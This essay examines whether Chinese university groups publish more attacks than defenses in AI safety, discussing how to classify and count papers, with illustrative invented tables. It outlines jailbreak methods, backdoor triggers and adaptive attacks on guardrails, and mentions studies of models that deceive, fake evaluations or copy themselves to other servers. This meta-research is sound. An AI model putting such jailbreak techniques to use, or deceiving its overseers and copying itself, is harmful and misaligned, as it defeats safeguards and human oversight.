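# Do Chinese university groups publish more attacks than defenses in AI safety, and are they unusual in this?

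## The claim and the background needed to judge it

In AI safety research, an attack paper's main contribution is to find, show or improve a way of making an AI system fail, and a defense paper's is to prevent, detect, limit or rule out such failures. People who follow Chinese AI from abroad often have the impression that university groups in China publish many attacks on language models and few defenses, and that Western universities keep a better balance. This impression may be right, but it is vague because it combines several claims that need different evidence.

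The question matters partly because foreigners who want to know how seriously China takes AI safety will probably rely on university papers, or on summaries of them. They have little else to go on. Chinese companies publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). China also lacks the independent nonprofits that do much of this research in the United States. Universities do the comparable work in China, according to the podcast notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Their papers are public and plentiful. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that tracks the field, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models in April 2026 alone, according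 to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

That reader's conclusion can influence both policy and funding. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument often heard in the American industry, that the United States should slow down but cannot unless China does, and China won't. Thompson adds that many of the people who make this argument also admit to knowing little about China. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) expects leaders in both countries to assume the worst about each other's safeguards when they have no information. Leaders in that position could easily believe that Chinese researchers mostly break models. A foundation that thinks China in particular lacks defenses will fund them there, which is a poor use of a China budget if the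 same shortage exists in Zurich and Pittsburgh.

### Safety training, jailbreaks and red-teaming

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, some of which describes how to do harmful things. Its developer then trains it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. The part of this later training that deals with harm is called safety training. It makes harmful answers much less likely but does not usually remove the knowledge they draw on, so the right input can sometimes still produce them.

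A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have prevented. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a fictional scene, some translate it into a language that the safety training barely covered, and some are odd strings of characters found by computer search. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes two more types. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, rewrote ordinary requests as computer code to test whether a model's safety training carried over. A group at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI used images against Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Attack papers also cover other failures, such as backdoors, where an attacker tampers with a model so that a hidden trigger later sets off bad behavior.

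Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Red-teamers use the same techniques as hostile attackers, but differ in their purpose and in how they handle the results. The researchers Wang and Jin, whose work the University of Illinois has publicized, develop jailbreaks and test them on language models, which they say helps make safeguards more robust. Anyone counting papers would still class a new jailbreak of theirs as an attack. A large number of attack papers is therefore not a sign of ill will, whether the researchers work in the United States or China.

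Chinese regulation uses the word "red-teaming" for a milder kind of test, which a company can pass without anyone having tried very hard to defeat the model's safeguards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released standards in March 2025 that require a developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it at least monthly, and check the model's answers against 31 listed risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines these standards in detail.

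### What a defense can consist of

Defenses act at different points between the request and the answer. The most direct is further training, in which the developer adds known jailbreaks, paired with proper refusals, to the training data and hopes the model learns to decline similar new inputs.

A guardrail is a filter or classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. The simplest kind checks each request before the model receives it and blocks or rewrites anything suspicious. Checking the output can catch a disguised request, because the answer may still be plainly harmful.

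In unlearning, the developer trains the model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a particular toxin, so that even a successful jailbreak reveals little. This is hard to do without also damaging the model's knowledge of related, harmless chemistry.

Companies can and do stack these measures. The newsletter AI Safety in China, which Concordia AI publishes, has covered a report by Alibaba on its alignment measures, its red-teaming and its tools for screening content. ("Alignment" is the broader effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them.)

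The same line of work may also produce both attack and defense papers. The Cognitive Revolution's notes pair *When Alignment Fails*, a November 2025 paper on attacks against models that control robots, with *STRONG-VLA*, a mitigation paper that followed about six months later. A count at the end of 2025 would have included the attack paper but not the defense.

### How researchers score an attack

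The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests in a test set for which the attack gets a harmful answer. Suppose a test set holds 200 harmful requests, and a jailbreak gets harmful answers to 130 of them. The rate is 130/200, or 65%. If the developer then adds a guardrail that catches 100 of those 130 answers, 30 still get through and the rate drops to 15%.

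An attack paper would report the 65% and a defense paper the fall to 15%, but both figures depend on choices that a reader can easily miss. A judge, often another language model, decides which answers count as harmful. If a stricter judge rejects 40 of the 130 answers as vague or wrong, the original rate drops to 45%. Allowing the attacker ten tries at each request instead of one raises the rate. The choice of requests also matters. Wang, of the Illinois group, complains that a standard test item asks for directions to make a bomb, which Wang says people don't actually ask these systems for. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, from a leading 2026 security conference, is a systematization paper (a security paper that organizes the existing research on a subject). According to the summary on the site Failure First, it finds the attack success rate inadequate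 as a single measure of safety.

The 15% rate is for a jailbreak whose inventor knew nothing about the guardrail. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defense, might bring the rate most of the way back to 65%. If a published defense has been tested only against attacks that predate it, its headline number may therefore overstate how well it protects a model.

### One Chinese term for safety and security

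English has two words where Chinese has one. Concordia AI's 2024 report explains the distinction as English-speaking researchers draw it: AI safety is about protecting against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, while AI security is about preventing attacks on the systems themselves. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*) covers both. Where the meaning is unclear, Concordia AI translates it as "AI safety/security". Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter ChinAI, uses the same double form for a report from a Chinese state think tank. (That report, incidentally, cites a jailbreak study from CISPA, a German research center, so its authors did not have to look to China for attacks.)

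In ordinary Chinese usage, then, a researcher who fools an image classifier or plants a backdoor is working on AI *anquan*. An American who does the same might call it security or adversarial machine learning, and never appear on a list of AI safety researchers. The boundary is blurry in English too, since Concordia AI limits its report to safety but still counts robustness to attack as part of it. Still, someone who compares Chinese papers selected under the broad term with Western papers selected under the narrow one will find more attacks among the Chinese papers, even if researchers in both places do identical work.

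The term also has a political side. China Media Project notes that violations of "core socialist values" come first on the regulator's list of 31 risks, and that sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat Taiwan's democratization as a threat to national unity. When its researcher asked Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programs, the models from DeepSeek and Zhipu replied with boilerplate about government policy. If safety training produced those replies, an input that gets a real answer is a jailbreak by the usual definition, even though few readers outside China would call that answer harmful.

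### Who has made the claim

In its full form the claim is surprisingly hard to pin on anyone. What exists in print is a set of neighboring remarks.

An older complaint, from around 2022, was that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and neglected questions closer to alignment, such as how to specify a system's goals. Robustness research includes both attacks and defenses, so a heavy focus on it doesn't show which is more common.

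Concordia AI's 2024 report comes closer to supporting the claim. It calls Chinese robustness work "strong" and picks out four examples: the rewriting of requests as code, the image attacks, a study of backdoors in AI agents, and a method for jailbreaking systems made of several agents. All four are attacks or tests for weaknesses, which fits the common impression. But alignment is the most common research direction in the report, and protective work appears under headings other than robustness. The report files papers on unlearning from Fudan University and ByteDance under alignment, and papers on watermarking AI-generated text and detecting deepfakes under "systemic safety". It also leaves out research on smaller models, which could shift the balance between attacks and defenses in either direction.

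News summaries may strengthen the impression, since a newly found weakness makes a better headline than a modest improvement in a filter. In 2026, AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* described a "wave" of Chinese research documenting how AI agents fail, for instance by putting finishing a task ahead of safety. An earlier issue led its technical news with a finding that models which reason over images and text are more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Neither item indicates how many defenses appeared in the same months.

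Two other criticisms of Chinese AI safety do not concern the balance of attacks and defenses in university papers. China Media Project objects that the official idea of safety puts political control first. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the impression that Chinese companies are starting to believe in human-level AI but do not yet believe in superintelligence. Readers might easily group these criticisms with the one about university papers, as claims that China does safety wrong.

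The most direct testimony against the claim comes from the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and found recent Chinese safety papers to be close counterparts of Western ones. This is also an impression, from a sympathetic visitor and based on a selection of papers. None of the statements for or against the claim includes a count of attacks and defenses.

### Three claims in one

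The common impression contains at least these claims:

1. Chinese university output is attack-heavy: it contains more attack papers than defense papers.
2. It is more attack-heavy than Western university output.
3. The difference comes from something about Chinese academia, and not from the mix of fields and venues in which Chinese researchers happen to publish.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose Chinese universities publish 200 attacks and 100 defenses. Their attack-to-defense ratio is 2, and their attack share (attacks divided by attacks and defenses together) is 67%. If Western universities publish 400 attacks and 200 defenses, their attack share is also 67%, so Chinese universities publish more attacks than defenses but are not unusual in this.

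If the Western share were 50%, there would be a real difference to explain, but it might still have nothing to do with how Chinese academics work within their fields. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is well known in statistics.

| | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese universities, computer security | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Chinese universities, language processing | 40 | 60 | 40% |
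| Chinese universities, both fields | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Western universities, computer security | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| Western universities, language processing | 180 | 270 | 40% |
| Western universities, both fields | 300 | 300 | 50% |

Within each field, the share of attack papers is the same for Chinese and Western groups. The totals differ only because two thirds of the Chinese papers are in computer security, compared with a quarter of the Western ones. That preference for computer security is a fact about Chinese academia, but it reflects which departments grew and whom they hired. It gives no reason to think that a Chinese security researcher is keener on attacks than an American one.

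Chinese groups could also publish more defenses than attacks and still be more attack-heavy than Western groups. This would happen if attacks made up 45% of the Chinese papers on attacks and defenses and 30% of the Western ones.

Separating the two questions also matters for explanations. People who accept the impression tend to explain it by saying that attacks need little computing power, that reviewers reward new ones, that benchmarks encourage them, or that China's own models are easy targets. A cause that operates everywhere, as reviewers' taste for novelty might, could lead the whole field to publish more attacks than defenses, but it could make China different only if it were stronger there.

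## Which papers count as attacks, as defenses and as Chinese

All three claims are about numbers of papers, so someone has to decide whether each paper is an attack, a defense or neither, and whether it is Chinese. From the same papers, one careful person could count two attacks for every defense and another could count slightly more defenses than attacks, without either making a mistake.

### Sorting by main contribution

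Zhang (2026), a researcher at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, offers a workable rule in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*. Zhang sorted more than a thousand papers by hand and gave each one label based on its main contribution. Evaluating an attack method counts as attack work, and certifying a model, which means proving that attacks of a certain kind and strength cannot succeed, counts as defense. Surveys, benchmarks, datasets and taxonomies count as "other", as do papers that are part attack and part defense with neither clearly dominant. Zhang leaves the "other" papers out of the attack-to-defense ratio.

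Zhang first looked at each paper's title and how the survey citing it described it, and consulted the abstract only if the label was still unclear. This makes it feasible to sort a thousand papers, but the label then depends partly on how the authors chose to present their work. A paper with an alarming title and a decent filter in its fifth section will probably be labeled an attack.

Some papers offer both an attack and a remedy. Deng, Liu and colleagues describe MasterKey, a framework they presented at the security conference NDSS, as an exploration of jailbreaks and countermeasures, but its main contribution is an attack. They report a way to work out how chatbots' undisclosed defenses operate, and automatically generated jailbreaks that succeed 21.58% of the time, against 7.33% for earlier methods. They also told the companies about their findings and called for stronger defenses, which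 is responsible but doesn't count as a defense.

The label would be harder to choose if the authors had also built a filter that stopped their own jailbreaks. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) avoided this choice in *LLM in the Middle*, a review of threats to systems built on language models, by keeping 198 papers that propose attacks, defenses or both. They excluded literature reviews. For example, a collection might hold 100 pure attacks, 50 pure defenses and 50 papers that do both. If the attack dominates in all 50 mixed papers, Zhang's rule gives 150 attacks to 50 defenses, a ratio of 3. If neither part dominates in any of them, the mixed papers are excluded and the ratio is 2. Counting each mixed paper as both an attack and a defense gives 150 to 100, a ratio of 1.5.

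Benchmarks are hard to classify because researchers often build them from attacks. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that the public files of JailbreakBench, a widely cited test set, contain 1,803 answers that five attack methods extracted from models. They argue that leaving such files unguarded gives attackers an open resource. But benchmarks are meant to compare methods, including defenses, so "other" seems the right label. The choice may matter less than expected, since Chu and colleagues collected 12 jailbreak benchmarks and 246 other papers on jailbreaks from the two years after ChatGPT's release. They also had to exclude papers in which researchers only tested a method on someone else's benchmark, because a keyword search returns those too.

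### Alignment training and other hard cases

Alignment training is probably the most important hard case to classify for China. Suppose a paper presents a better way to train a model on human ratings, and the model then gives half as many harmful answers to ordinary requests. The paper names no attack or vulnerability, so it is hard to call a defense under Zhang's wording. But it could still count as one, because jailbreaks are only needed to get past safety training.

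The example below uses invented figures. It starts from a count of 200 attacks and 100 defenses by one set of groups. These groups have also published 120 papers on alignment training and 60 benchmarks built from attacks.

| Treatment of the other 180 papers | Attacks | Defenses | Ratio | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are "other" | 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Alignment training is defense | 200 | 220 | 0.9 | 48% |
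| Benchmarks are attacks | 260 | 100 | 2.6 | 72% |
| Both changes | 260 | 220 | 1.2 | 54% |

Counting the alignment papers as defenses lowers the ratio of attacks to defenses from 2 to below 1. A real count of Chinese papers could shift in the same way, since alignment was the most common research direction in Concordia AI's 2024 collection. A count of Western papers could too. The main argument against including alignment training is that the category has no clear limits. Almost any paper on making a chatbot better behaved would qualify, and there is no similarly open-ended category of attacks to balance it. It seems best to leave general alignment work out of the main figure and to give a second figure that includes it.

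Unlearning is similarly hard to classify. Concordia AI files it under alignment, whereas Zhang's tally for one survey of unlearning lists 40 papers as defenses and none as attacks. Removing dangerous knowledge is plainly a defense against misuse. Researchers may also remove a person's records at that person's request, which protects privacy but does little against jailbreaks. The label therefore has to depend on what the authors set out to remove.

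Research on the internal activity that makes a model refuse requests can help people both strengthen refusals and switch them off. *The State of AI Safety in China* puts interpretability under "monitoring", and under Zhang's rule such a paper is "other" unless its authors go on to build mainly an attack or mainly a defense. But if they demonstrate their finding by switching refusals off, two readers could easily disagree about the label. In a serious count, two people should therefore label the papers separately, and the count should be published with how often they agreed. Chu and colleagues did this when they rated the quality of benchmark code.

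Anti-facial-recognition tools help people avoid identification by cameras. Zhang counts them as attacks because they evade or defeat a recognition system. Among the papers cited in one survey of these tools, Zhang finds 48 attacks and 13 defenses, a ratio of 3.7. A reader concerned with the person being filmed might swap the two labels, which would lower the ratio to 0.27. Zhang's choice is the consistent one, because "attack" then always means an attack on the AI system, whoever benefits. However, a high attack count may include work that many people would call protective.

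### Assigning a paper to a country

Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, describe the usual ways to credit papers to countries. Full counting gives every contributing country credit for a whole paper. Fractional counting divides one credit, either equally among the authors or by the addresses, organizations or countries on the paper. A third approach gives the whole credit to the first author or to the corresponding author, who handles inquiries about the work. In their example of a paper with five authors in three countries, one country receives a credit of 1 under full counting, between 0.33 and 0.50 under the fractional rules, 0 by first author and 1 by corresponding author.

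In computer science, the first author usually does most of the work, and the last author often leads the group. Concordia AI used the last two or three names on each paper to identify the leading Chinese safety groups. To include a paper in its overall collection, it required only a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", which takes more judgment to apply.

Three early jailbreak papers show how much the choice of rule affects which papers count as Chinese. *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) has six authors. Four, including the first and last, are at Hong Kong Baptist University, one is at the University of Sydney, and one is at both Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Lab. MasterKey has nine authors. Five, including the first and last, are at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, two are at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in mainland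 China, one is at the University of New South Wales, and one is at Virginia Tech. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced CipherChat, has seven authors spread across the Chinese University of Hong Kong's home and Shenzhen campuses and Tencent.

The table shows how much mainland university output each paper represents. In the fractional row, each author counts for an equal share of the paper, and if an author has two affiliations, that share is split between them.

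| Counting rule | DeepInception | MasterKey | CipherChat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any author | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| First author | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last author | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction of authors | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

Depending on the counting rule, the three papers count as three Chinese university papers, one, none, or about half of one. Someone who judged by surnames would probably call all three Chinese and might not notice that only two of MasterKey's nine authors gave a mainland address. Such errors could easily contribute to the common impression of Chinese research, since many researchers with Chinese names work in Singapore, Australia and the United States.

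Papers from Hong Kong and Macau should be counted separately from mainland papers. Universities there are in China, but they have their own funding and hiring systems, and explanations based on mainland academic culture may not apply to them. Each campus should be classified by its location, so the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong counts as a mainland university. Singapore is another country, and its papers belong in neither the Chinese nor the Western total.

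Company co-authors also make it hard to classify a paper as university work. Under the fractional rule, mainland institutions have 86% of the credit for CipherChat, but mainland universities have only 21%, because most of the difference belongs to Tencent. The first author was a student at the Shenzhen campus and a Tencent intern at the time, and the last author was a Tencent employee, so it is hard to say whether this is university research with company help or the reverse. Chinese companies may also do their research abroad. Concordia AI left ByteDance's research team off its map of Chinese safety groups because the relevant researchers were in the United States.

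Joint papers between Chinese and Western universities narrow the gap between the two groups' attack shares. DeepInception and MasterKey both have authors in the West, so full counting adds each paper to both the Chinese and the Western total. Suppose that attacks make up 70 of 100 purely Chinese papers, 50 of 100 purely Western papers and 30 of 50 joint papers. Without the joint papers, the attack shares are 70% and 50%. With the joint papers in both totals, they are 67% and 53%, so the gap shrinks by a third.

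Waltman and van Eck recommend fractional counting for comparisons between countries, preferably by author or by address. Their argument concerns citation statistics, where full counting favors fields with a lot of collaboration, so it doesn't automatically apply to a simple count of papers. But full counting is flawed there too, because the countries' totals add up to more papers than the world has produced, as *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) explains. The review also notes that the two methods may measure different things, which is a reason to keep both. Full counting shows how many papers a country took part in, and fractional counting is closer to how much of the work it did.

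### Pooled ratios, averaged ratios and attack share

There are two common ways to combine several collections of labeled papers into one attack-to-defense ratio. A pooled ratio divides the total number of attacks by the total number of defenses. A mean of ratios averages the ratios of the individual collections. The two results can be far apart, as three of the surveys in Zhang's data show.

| Subject of the survey | Attacks | Defenses | Ratio | Attack share |
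|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that a model resists attack | 19 | 162 | 0.12 | 10% |
| Inferring private training data | 45 | 6 | 7.5 | 88% |
| Copying models stored on devices | 30 | 26 | 1.15 | 54% |
| All three, pooled | 94 | 194 | 0.48 | 33% |
| Mean of the three | | | 2.92 | 51% |

The pooled ratio is about two defenses for every attack, but the mean ratio is nearly three attacks for every defense. The large survey of proofs dominates the pooled ratio because pooling gives each paper equal weight. Averaging gives each survey equal weight, so the second survey's ratio of 7.5 has the largest effect on the mean. These three surveys are an extreme selection, but Zhang's headline figures also come from different methods. The 1.24 is a pooled ratio and the 2.15 is a mean, so it would be a mistake to read the gap between them as a finding.

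Specialists in research statistics have debated whether to pool or average citation figures. Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a new crown indicator*, invented two research groups and showed that pooling put one ahead, 1.67 to 1.53, while averaging put the other ahead, 1.70 to 1.50. They preferred averaging for citations because it treats papers in different fields equally. *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre* (2010) replies to critics who had called pooling invalid. Waltman and colleagues also thought it much too extreme to reject pooling in every field of science. They pointed out that income per person in the European Union should be calculated by dividing total income by total population, because averaging the national figures would give Malta the same weight as Germany.

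The balance of a country's research resembles the income example, since the question is how many attacks its universities together publish for each defense. Pooling therefore suits it better. The two methods may give different results here. van Zyl (2013), in *A simulation study to check the accuracy of approximating averages of ratios*, found no significant difference between them in realistic citation problems, and cites a proof that they agree when the ratios are uncorrelated with their denominators. Surveys of attacks and defenses are unlikely to meet that condition, because a survey organized around a defensive technique will have both many defenses and a low ratio. Pooling requires removing duplicates, since several surveys may cite the same paper, and Zhang did this by matching titles.

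Attack share is easier to compare across collections than the ratio of attacks to defenses. If one collection has four attacks per defense and another has four defenses per attack, their ratios of 4 and 0.25 average 2.1, which suggests an excess of attacks. Their attack shares, 80% and 20%, average 50%. The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes in the count when there are few defenses. Zhang found 172 attacks and 5 defenses among the references of a survey on attacking models without access to their internals, a ratio of 34.4. Two more defenses would lower the ratio to 24.6 but the share only from 97% to 96%. A collection with attacks but no defenses has no ratio, but its attack share is 100%.

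### Papers, citations and influence

Counting papers gives a little-read workshop paper the same weight as a widely read one. Counting citations instead can reverse the result. If one attack paper has 2,000 citations and 20 defense papers have 50 each, defenses lead by 20 to 1 in papers, but attacks lead by 2 to 1 in citations. Someone who follows the field from a distance will mostly hear about the famous attack, which may be one source of the impression that Chinese groups publish more attacks than defenses.

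Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence. Chu and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between benchmarks and other safety papers, but the benchmarks received more stars, which programmers give to projects they like on the code-hosting site GitHub. Among the benchmarks, citations also rose with the prominence of the best-known author (a correlation of 0.73). International papers tend to attract more citations than domestic ones, according to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, so weighting Chinese papers by citations would favor those that are only partly Chinese. None of these measures shows whether a company has used a defense in a product.

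Zhang's totals measure something between output and influence. A paper is included only if a survey cited it, but it counts once, however many other citations it has. Recent papers are underrepresented because surveys take time to write and publish. Zhang acknowledges that the result reflects how surveys represent the field and does not directly measure what researchers publish.

### The definition from here on

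From here on, a paper's label depends on its main contribution, following Zhang's rule. Surveys, benchmarks and undecided papers are "other". General alignment training is also "other", but where the source allows, a second figure includes it among the defenses. Unlearning is a defense when it aims to remove dangerous knowledge or to stop a model from leaking private data to an attacker.

A paper counts as Chinese university output if at least one author lists a university in mainland China, with or without company co-authors. Outsiders can check this rule most easily, although it is generous in including papers like MasterKey. Any count by first author or by fractions must be labeled as such. Universities in Hong Kong and Macau are counted separately. The same rule applies to universities in North America, Europe and Australia, and a joint paper counts for both sides. The main measure is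 the pooled attack share, reported with the numbers of attacks and defenses wherever a source provides them.

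## What Chinese university groups publish

The fullest record of Chinese safety research is Concordia AI's database of papers on frontier AI, which covers the most capable general models and specialized models with dangerous uses, such as those for bioengineering. In 2024 its categories did not separate attacks from defenses, so any test of the claim that Chinese universities publish more attacks than defenses has to rely on broader research directions and the papers that Concordia AI describes individually.

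### Growth in papers and groups

Concordia AI collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 for *The State of AI Safety in China*. They averaged 6 a month over the first seven months and nearly 15 a month over the next six, or roughly 130 in all. EconoTimes reports that the monthly figure had reached about 36 by June 2025 and 57 by April 2026. Each of these later figures covers a single month, and researchers tend to release papers around conference deadlines, so the trend between them is less certain than the earlier averages. But the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who consulted Concordia AI's website in summer 2026, also puts recent output at 50 to 60 papers a month.

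Growth on this scale could make the research seem attack-heavy even if the balance between attacks and defenses had not changed. If a quarter of the papers had been attacks throughout, Chinese groups would have published about four attack papers a month in early 2024 and 14 in April 2026.

Concordia AI also lists key research groups. In 2024, a group qualified if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on three or more papers in the collection. Eleven groups qualified, compared with 13 on the October 2023 list, which had a much lower threshold. Concordia AI dropped five groups for lack of recent papers, added four, and merged two at Tsinghua University because Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both.

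The July 2026 edition has 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Some of the increase in key groups was to be expected, because a group needs three papers to qualify and everyone is publishing more. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. EconoTimes cites Nick Corvino, who wrote about the field for the newsletter ChinaTalk and argues that China's funding structure and nonprofit rules favor work inside established institutions. If he is right, universities will probably continue to produce most of this research.

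### Research directions

The 2024 collection has four main directions. Alignment covers controlling what AI systems are inclined to do, and robustness covers their resilience to outside interference. Systemic safety covers wider risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes. Monitoring includes evaluations, interpretability and other topics, including trojans (also called backdoors).

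Alignment was the largest research direction in the collection, so there were fewer papers on robustness than on alignment. If nearly all the attack papers were on robustness, as Concordia AI's examples suggest, there were also fewer attack papers than alignment papers. A reader who counts alignment training as defense could then reasonably conclude that Chinese frontier research in 2023 and 2024 did not include more attacks than defenses.

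This inference has two weak points. Some attacks may have been among the trojan papers, which were counted separately from robustness. Some alignment papers only measure or discuss alignment, so they wouldn't count as defenses even under a generous rule. Under the stricter rule, which excludes general alignment work, the size of the alignment category is no evidence of whether attacks outnumber defenses.

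The categories may also make robustness research look more focused on attacks than it is. If one team finds a new jailbreak and another trains a model to refuse it, the first paper belongs under robustness, but the second could easily go under alignment because it changes how the model tends to behave. Someone who reads only the robustness papers would then see the attack but miss the defense.

A breakdown of the newest papers by research direction would have the same limits. The 2026 edition, by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, covers July 2025 to June 2026, which produced around 550 papers if output rose steadily. The share of papers on robustness would give a rough upper limit on the share of attacks. If it were 15%, for example, it would be hard to call the whole collection attack-heavy. But finding the ratio of attacks to defenses would require labeling the individual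 papers.

### A count of the papers Concordia AI highlighted in 2024

Concordia AI's 2024 report briefly describes about 24 papers and credits at least one mainland university on 16 of them. The sample is small, and Concordia AI chose the papers to illustrate each research direction, so their proportions may not match those of the full collection. Still, they are the closest thing to a labeled set of Chinese frontier papers from that period.

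Three of the 16 are attacks. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors in AI agents and had substantial success with agents that shop online or use software tools. TSAIL, the Statistical AI and Learning Group at Tsinghua, worked with the company RealAI on the image attacks against Bard and GPT-4V. The same group also attacked systems made of several agents, using a team of chatbots to simulate threats at different levels and in different roles.

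Four papers are protective in some sense. Fudan University's natural language processing group wrote one on unlearning and another on watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated text so that people can identify the text later. The University of Science and Technology of China and Microsoft Research Asia worked on controlling the misuse of AI in science, particularly chemistry, and built a red-teaming benchmark. A team that included the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong studied using language models to detect deepfakes.

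The other nine papers include two new methods for alignment. The remaining seven are evaluations, interpretability studies and discussions of risk or alignment.

| What counts as a defense | Attacks | Defenses | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and control of scientific misuse | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Also watermarking and deepfake detection | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Also new alignment methods | 3 | 6 | 33% |

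The first row is closest to the definition of a defense as something that stops an AI system from failing. Watermarks and deepfake detectors mostly protect people from the output of systems that are working as intended. The first row counts the Fudan unlearning paper as a defense on the assumption that it is about dangerous or private knowledge. Without that paper, the count would be three attacks to one defense. The numbers are so small that relabeling one paper could change whether there are more attacks or defenses.

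The sample gives firmer evidence about how much of the research is neither attack nor defense. Under the strictest rule, 11 of the 16 papers count as "other", and under the most generous rule, seven do. An attack-to-defense ratio for this kind of research would therefore describe only part of what the groups do.

### Differences between groups

Of the groups with several highlighted papers, Fudan's natural language processing group looks the most focused on defense. None of its four highlighted papers is mainly an attack. One is on unlearning, another is on watermarking, and a third develops an evolutionary method for aligning agents with social norms. The fourth presents ToolSword, a framework for examining safety problems when language models learn to use tools.

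At Peking University, Yang Yaodong worked on the social side of alignment and on weak-to-strong correction, in which a weaker model helps to correct a stronger one. These papers count as "other" under the stricter rule, so a group like Yang's would add almost nothing to a count of attacks and defenses, however much it published on making models safe. Leaving the group out would distort the picture of Peking University by making the backdoor paper stand out.

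On this evidence, Tianjin University's natural language processing laboratory mainly evaluates models. It tested whether researchers can control a model's values across languages, and its OpenEval benchmark checks models for tendencies such as seeking power and cooperating with other AI systems.

TSAIL comes closest to the common impression that Chinese groups mostly publish attacks, since both of its highlighted papers are attacks. But two papers from 2023 and 2024 are too few to characterize a laboratory, and they don't show what it has published since. Fudan's highlighted papers lean toward defenses, and the same caution applies to them. A group's full list of papers for a given year would be much better evidence than the ones an outside reader found notable.

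Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AI Security Lab joined the list of key groups in 2024. Its highlighted paper, which one of its professors wrote with an international team, examines the risks of using language model agents in science and suggests ways to reduce them.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

The subjects Concordia AI picks for its newsletter suggest that attacks have been one interest among many. In early 2025, *AI Safety in China #19* featured papers on "superalignment", the problem of aligning systems more capable than people. After an issue with the jailbreak finding on images and text, *AI Safety in China #21* covered deception by AI systems. *AI Safety in China #23* covered safer models of proteins and the ability of agents to copy themselves, and *AI Safety in China #24* covered more realistic benchmarks.

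An editor chose these papers, and an editor who cares about loss of control will naturally favor papers on deception over another jailbreak paper. The list shows that Chinese researchers work on much besides attacks, but not how often they do.

The Cognitive Revolution's host names nine Chinese papers, dated December 2024 to July 2026, from universities and other institutes. One, the robotics paper *When Alignment Fails*, is an attack, and two are defenses. *STRONG-VLA*, the follow-up to *When Alignment Fails*, first trains a robot-controlling model to withstand interference and then trains it on its tasks, and the protection largely survives the second step. The other defense was unpublished when its authors presented it at an event around Shanghai's World AI Conference. It is meant to confine hazardous abilities to particular parts of a model, which an operator could then switch off or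 remove.

The remaining six are evaluations, interpretability studies and a broader research proposal. *Evaluation Faking*, for example, is about models that behave differently when someone is testing them, and *DeceptionBench* measures deceptive behavior in realistic situations. The nine papers can't establish a ratio of attacks to defenses, because the host chose them to show how closely Chinese research resembles Western research, and they would be less than 2% of a year's output. As in the 2024 sample, though, most of them are neither attacks nor defenses.

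In July 2026 the host also attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI. Researchers there credited earlier work by Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Apollo is known for studying deception, and Palisade for showing that a model could copy itself to another server. If students at the hub follow these examples, they will probably write many evaluation papers, which demonstrate dangerous behavior but offer no new attack or defense.

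### Where "attack-heavy" fits

Alignment was the largest direction in Chinese frontier safety research in 2024, and much of the work observers have singled out since then is on evaluations and interpretability, so "attack-heavy" seems to be the wrong description of the field as a whole. Whether it produces more attacks than defenses is a narrower question that is still open. Attacks make up 60% of the 2024 sample under the strictest rule, but that share is based on five papers, too few to support a conclusion about hundreds.

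The claim that Chinese university groups mostly publish attacks is more accurate for research on jailbreaks and other direct attacks. None of the four robustness papers that Concordia AI highlighted in 2024 is a defense, though this may be partly because Concordia AI files remedies under alignment. Even so, a foreign reader who follows only jailbreak papers would have good reason to believe the claim.

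The claim is most plausible for security laboratories, but Concordia AI's data help least there because the collection deliberately excludes most AI security research, along with research on smaller models. A laboratory could publish a dozen attacks on face recognition a year without adding a paper to the count or appearing among the 28 key groups.

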